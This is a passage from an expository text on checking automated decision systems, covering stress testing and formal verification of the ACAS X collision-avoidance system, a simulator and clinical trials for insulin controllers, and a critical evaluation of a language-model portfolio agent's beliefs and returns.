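| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 436 | 363 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 41,060 | 18,730 | 54% |

How much safer ACAS X is than TCAS depends heavily on which encounters the testers choose, so no single percentage describes the benefit. ACAS X also alerted pilots about half as often as TCAS and reversed its advice 46 percent less often.

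An earlier version did worse than TCAS when aircraft approached closely spaced parallel runways, issuing 10,363 advisories compared with 7,580 from TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that the designers had left parallel approaches out of the decision model because such approaches carry little risk unless someone makes a mistake. That was reasonable for predicting collisions, but the system also had to avoid disturbing pilots who were flying normally, and the model was incomplete for that purpose.

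A better average can also hide encounters in which the new system fails and the old one doesn't. *Adaptive Stress Testing* describes a search for them that runs ACAS X and TCAS side by side in two copies of a simulator. The search is rewarded if the ACAS X run ends in a near collision and penalized by the same amount if the TCAS run does. Without a near collision, its score is higher the closer the aircraft come with ACAS X and the farther apart they stay with TCAS. More likely events also score higher, as in ordinary stress testing.

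Lee and colleagues applied the ordinary method to an ACAS X prototype in 2015. The near collisions they found involved pilots who maneuvered against the advice, sharp turns, and altitude changes at unlucky moments. A near collision doesn't always mean the advice was bad, since it can also happen when a pilot is correctly told to climb but descends instead.

### The proof and the table

Stress testing finds individual failures but can't show which parts of the table are safe. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) therefore worked out the positions from which each piece of advice is certain to prevent a near collision. They assumed that ACAS X knows exactly where both aircraft are, that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, and that the pilot follows the advice.

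Suppose an aircraft is flying level when its pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Another aircraft is straight ahead at the same altitude. The pilot must accelerate upward at a quarter of gravity or more, which is about 8 feet per second squared, so she reaches the advised speed within 3.1 seconds. After that, t seconds from the start, she has climbed at least

25t − 39 feet

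The pilot is therefore 100 feet higher after about 5.6 seconds. If the aircraft approach each other at 800 feet per second, they cover about 4,400 feet in that time. They must then still be 500 feet apart, so the advice is safe if they start about 4,900 feet apart or more. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, they must start about 8,900 feet apart or more. The proofs are stricter, because they also cover cases where she accelerates the wrong way during the delay.

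Jeannin and colleagues proved general formulas of this kind with a theorem prover, then compared them with the table's advice at all 648.6 billion stored combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advice. Assuming a three-second delay, they found that the advice failed the safety test at 2.3 percent of these combinations, although some other advice would have passed. The other 97.7 percent include combinations where no advice passes, so they are not all safe.

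In one failure, the pilot was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The other aircraft was 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, and was descending just as fast. If both had continued, she would have passed about 1,000 feet above it. ACAS X told her not to climb. If she had leveled off at once, she would have gained only about 155 feet while the other aircraft descended about 1,110, leaving them within 70 feet of each other vertically when they met.

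The main cause was the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers began to improve. The researchers had found a fault in the model by checking a decision. An average over millions of encounters would not have pointed to the fault as directly, although the developers also found a very similar failure on their own through simulation.

The analysis was too strict in assuming that the pilot would follow the first advice forever, since ACAS X can correct its advice a second later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) allowed for one later correction. The number of failures fell from about 15 billion to between 32 and 899 million, depending on how quickly the pilot responds and how hard she might accelerate.

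In one of the remaining cases, both aircraft were descending, 300 feet apart vertically and 1,500 feet apart horizontally. ACAS X instructed the pilot to maintain her descent of 2,000 feet per minute. By the time she could respond to a second instruction, it would have been too late to climb out of danger, and the fastest descent ACAS X can instruct is only 2,500 feet per minute. An initial instruction to climb would have kept the aircraft apart.

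These counts do not measure risk, because a point in the table may be a combination of values that almost never occurs in flight. The count can also fall as conditions get worse, since a point counts as a failure only if better advice exists. In one comparison, longer pilot delays reduced failures from 266 million to 32 million, while the number of points with no safe advice rose from 11.0 billion to 11.6 billion. Developers therefore need simulations based on radar data to judge which failures matter most, and the formal analysis to find failures that the simulations may never reach.

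The formal analysis has its own model, which can also be wrong. It covers the stored points in the table but not the values between them, and it assumes that aircraft fly straight, which real aircraft don't always do. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) relaxes the assumption of straight flight by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. It proves conditions under which one pilot can always avoid a near collision, whatever the other does within stated limits. The proof doesn't guarantee that the pilot will choose a safe maneuver.

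### Simulated patients and real ones

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An insulin controller reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose from a pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over time, while too much can make a person lose consciousness within hours. Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova built a simulator that lets developers test controllers before trying them on people. The simulator is a test model, and the controller makes the decisions that need checking.

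*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the first version. Its equations track glucose from the gut and liver into the blood and then the tissues, and insulin from under the skin to where it acts. The researchers based the equations on detailed measurements of 204 people without diabetes. They then removed the body's own insulin from the model, added insulin from a pump, and adjusted the averages to suit people with type 1 diabetes. They lacked equally detailed data on patients, so they assumed that patients differ from one another about as much as healthy people do.

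The simulator contains 300 virtual patients, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children, because a dose that suits one person can harm another. Suppose a controller gives 3 units of insulin to each of two people whose glucose is 220 milligrams per deciliter. If each unit lowers the first person's glucose by 30, it falls to 130, which is fine. If each unit lowers the second person's glucose by 60, it falls to 40, which is dangerously low. A controller tested only on an average patient might pass and still harm the second person. The simulator also imitates the errors of particular glucose sensors and the way particular pumps deliver insulin.

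As evidence for the model, the researchers showed that a unit of insulin lowered glucose by similar amounts, with similar variation, in virtual and real patients. They also reproduced glucose recordings from children in clinical trials and from adults in whom doctors had deliberately lowered glucose. In January 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. In 2014, Visentin and colleagues compared an updated version with 96 after-meal glucose recordings from 24 patients and found that it represented the variation among them well.

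This evidence concerns the range of patients rather than any individual, which suits the simulator's purpose. To reject a dangerous controller, developers need virtual patients who respond as some real people do, but they don't need to know which virtual patient matches which person.

The first version of the simulator kept each virtual patient's sensitivity to insulin the same all day, whereas a real person's changes between breakfast and dinner. It also represented very low glucose poorly and omitted glucagon, a hormone that helps raise glucose. Dalla Man and colleagues added glucagon and a better model of low glucose in the version they described in 2014, and Visentin and colleagues made insulin sensitivity vary over the day in 2018. The original tests also left out exercise, illness and stress, which affect glucose.

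Kovatchev, Cobelli and colleagues (2010) tested a controller's decisions on people in *Multinational Study of Subcutaneous Model-Predictive Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus*. They had designed the controller entirely on the simulator, without animal trials. Twenty adults in the US, Italy and France each spent two 22-hour sessions in a clinic. In one session they chose their own insulin doses under a doctor's supervision, and in the other the controller chose the doses for 14.5 hours. Under the controller, episodes of low glucose at night fell from 23 to 5, and the share of the night that patients spent in the target range rose from 64 to 78 percent.

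The earlier trial was small, short and closely supervised. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested a later controller from the Virginia group in daily life, in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. They assigned 112 people to the controller and 56 to a pump and sensor without it. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61 to 71 percent with the controller and stayed at 59 percent without it. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day.

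The controllers therefore worked in people as well as in simulation, but this doesn't prove that the simulator was accurate. A controller measures glucose every few minutes, so it can correct many of the errors caused by its designers' model. If insulin works more slowly than they expected, for example, its readings will show that glucose is still high. Developers also had no reason to give patients the controllers that failed in simulation, so the trials don't show whether any of those would have worked.

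In the longer trial, one person using the controller developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by a lack of insulin, after the tube that carries insulin from the pump into the body failed. Even a perfect model of glucose and insulin would not have predicted the failure, and the right dose does not help if the insulin never arrives, so developers have to test for equipment faults separately.

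### A portfolio agent

Dixon recommends checking beliefs, forecasts, policy and objective separately, and tried this on an agent that manages a portfolio. Once a month, the agent sends recent market and economic data and its previous beliefs to an OpenAI language model, which estimates the probability that the economy is in each of five states: an AI boom, a soft landing, an inflation shock, a recession or a crisis. Other software turns these beliefs into expected returns and divides the money among seven large-company stocks, a gold fund and a bond fund.

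The test used market data from June 2024 to June 2026 but covered only 18 of the agent's monthly decisions. Nobody can observe the true state of an economy directly, so Dixon labeled each period afterward according to the returns that followed. The table compares the agent's beliefs with these proxy labels. For comparison with the agent's Brier scores, the last column shows the score of a forecaster who gives every state a probability of 0.2 each month. Lower scores are better.

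| State | Agent's average probability | Share of periods with that label | Agent's Brier score | Score from always giving 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI boom | 0.074 | 0.278 | 0.255 | 0.207 |
| Soft landing | 0.075 | 0.222 | 0.202 | 0.173 |
| Inflation shock | 0.165 | 0.167 | 0.142 | 0.140 |
| Recession | 0.136 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.040 |
| Crisis | 0.550 | 0.333 | 0.336 | 0.240 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.957 | 0.800 |

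The agent believed the economy was in crisis far more often than the labels support, and it did worse overall than a forecaster who knew nothing about the economy. Dixon describes its beliefs about inflation shocks as almost perfectly calibrated, because their average probability of 0.165 nearly equals the observed share of periods with shocks, 0.167. But the Brier score shows that the agent was no better than the uninformed forecaster at identifying those periods.

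The evidence against the agent's beliefs is weak too. With only 18 periods, a gap as large as the one for crises could arise by chance (p = 0.065), although the gaps for booms and soft landings are statistically significant. The labels may also be unfair, because if a market is close to collapse in March but recovers in April, a belief in a crisis may have been sensible but would still be scored as wrong. Dixon treats the results as exploratory for these reasons. He also suggests that the "crisis" state may combine several kinds of uncertainty, such as wars and fears of recession. In that case, better calibration would not be enough, and the list of states would have to change.

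The portfolio nevertheless did well by some measures. One of the comparison strategies was simply to put equal amounts into every asset:

| Measure | Agent | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 15.9% | 23.1% |
| Volatility | 10.9% | 17.5% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.681 | 1.259 |
| Sortino ratio | 1.351 | 2.474 |

The agent had the highest Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) of the six strategies tested, but ranked fifth on the Sortino ratio, which counts only downward swings as risk. An investor who doesn't mind sudden gains might therefore prefer equal weighting, even though its largest fall was deeper than the agent's.

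Chance could also explain the agent's lead in the Sharpe ratio. Over such a short period, the typical error in one strategy's ratio is about 0.8, nearly twice the lead of 0.42. The errors of two strategies partly cancel when they hold the same shares, but 18 decisions are still too few to establish which strategy is better. The comparison with risk parity, which gives more money to steadier assets, also looks doubtful because its results are exactly the same as those of equal weighting, and the two should normally differ.

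Dixon tested whether the beliefs helped by running the agent on market data alone. The Sharpe ratio fell from 1.681 to 1.598. He takes this as evidence that the beliefs contribute to good decisions, but the difference is small, and it doesn't show that the beliefs were accurate. An agent that expects a crisis more than half the time will probably invest cautiously, which can raise the Sharpe ratio even if no crisis comes. Similarly, Model A overstated the risk at the crossing, which made the car brake correctly. Dixon could test this explanation by correcting the excess belief in crises and running the agent again.

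Dixon paid less attention to the forecasts that link the beliefs to the portfolio. His framework includes a direct check on them, the correlation between forecast and actual returns, but he doesn't report it in his results. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether the agent predicted returns well or just held safer assets. The language model may also have had an unfair advantage, because its training data could have included news about how some of the test months turned out.

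The verdict on the agent also depends on the objective. Dixon ranks the strategies by

U = μ − λσ²

where μ is the average annual return, σ² is the variance of returns (the square of the volatility), and λ is how much the investor dislikes risk. His figures imply an average return of 18.4 percent for the agent and 22.1 percent for equal weighting. He set λ at 3.5, which he chose to produce volatility like that of a typical balanced portfolio. If both portfolios stay as they were, other values give these results:

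| Dislike of risk, λ | Agent's utility | Equal weighting's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.172 | 0.190 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.159 |
| 3.5 | 0.142 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.124 | 0.067 |

The agent wins only if λ is above about 2. Dixon varied λ between 2 and 5 in the agent's own settings and found that its results changed little. This shows that the agent is not very sensitive to the setting, but it doesn't show that the agent is the right choice for an investor who would accept larger swings for the higher return, and market data can't determine how much risk an investor should accept.
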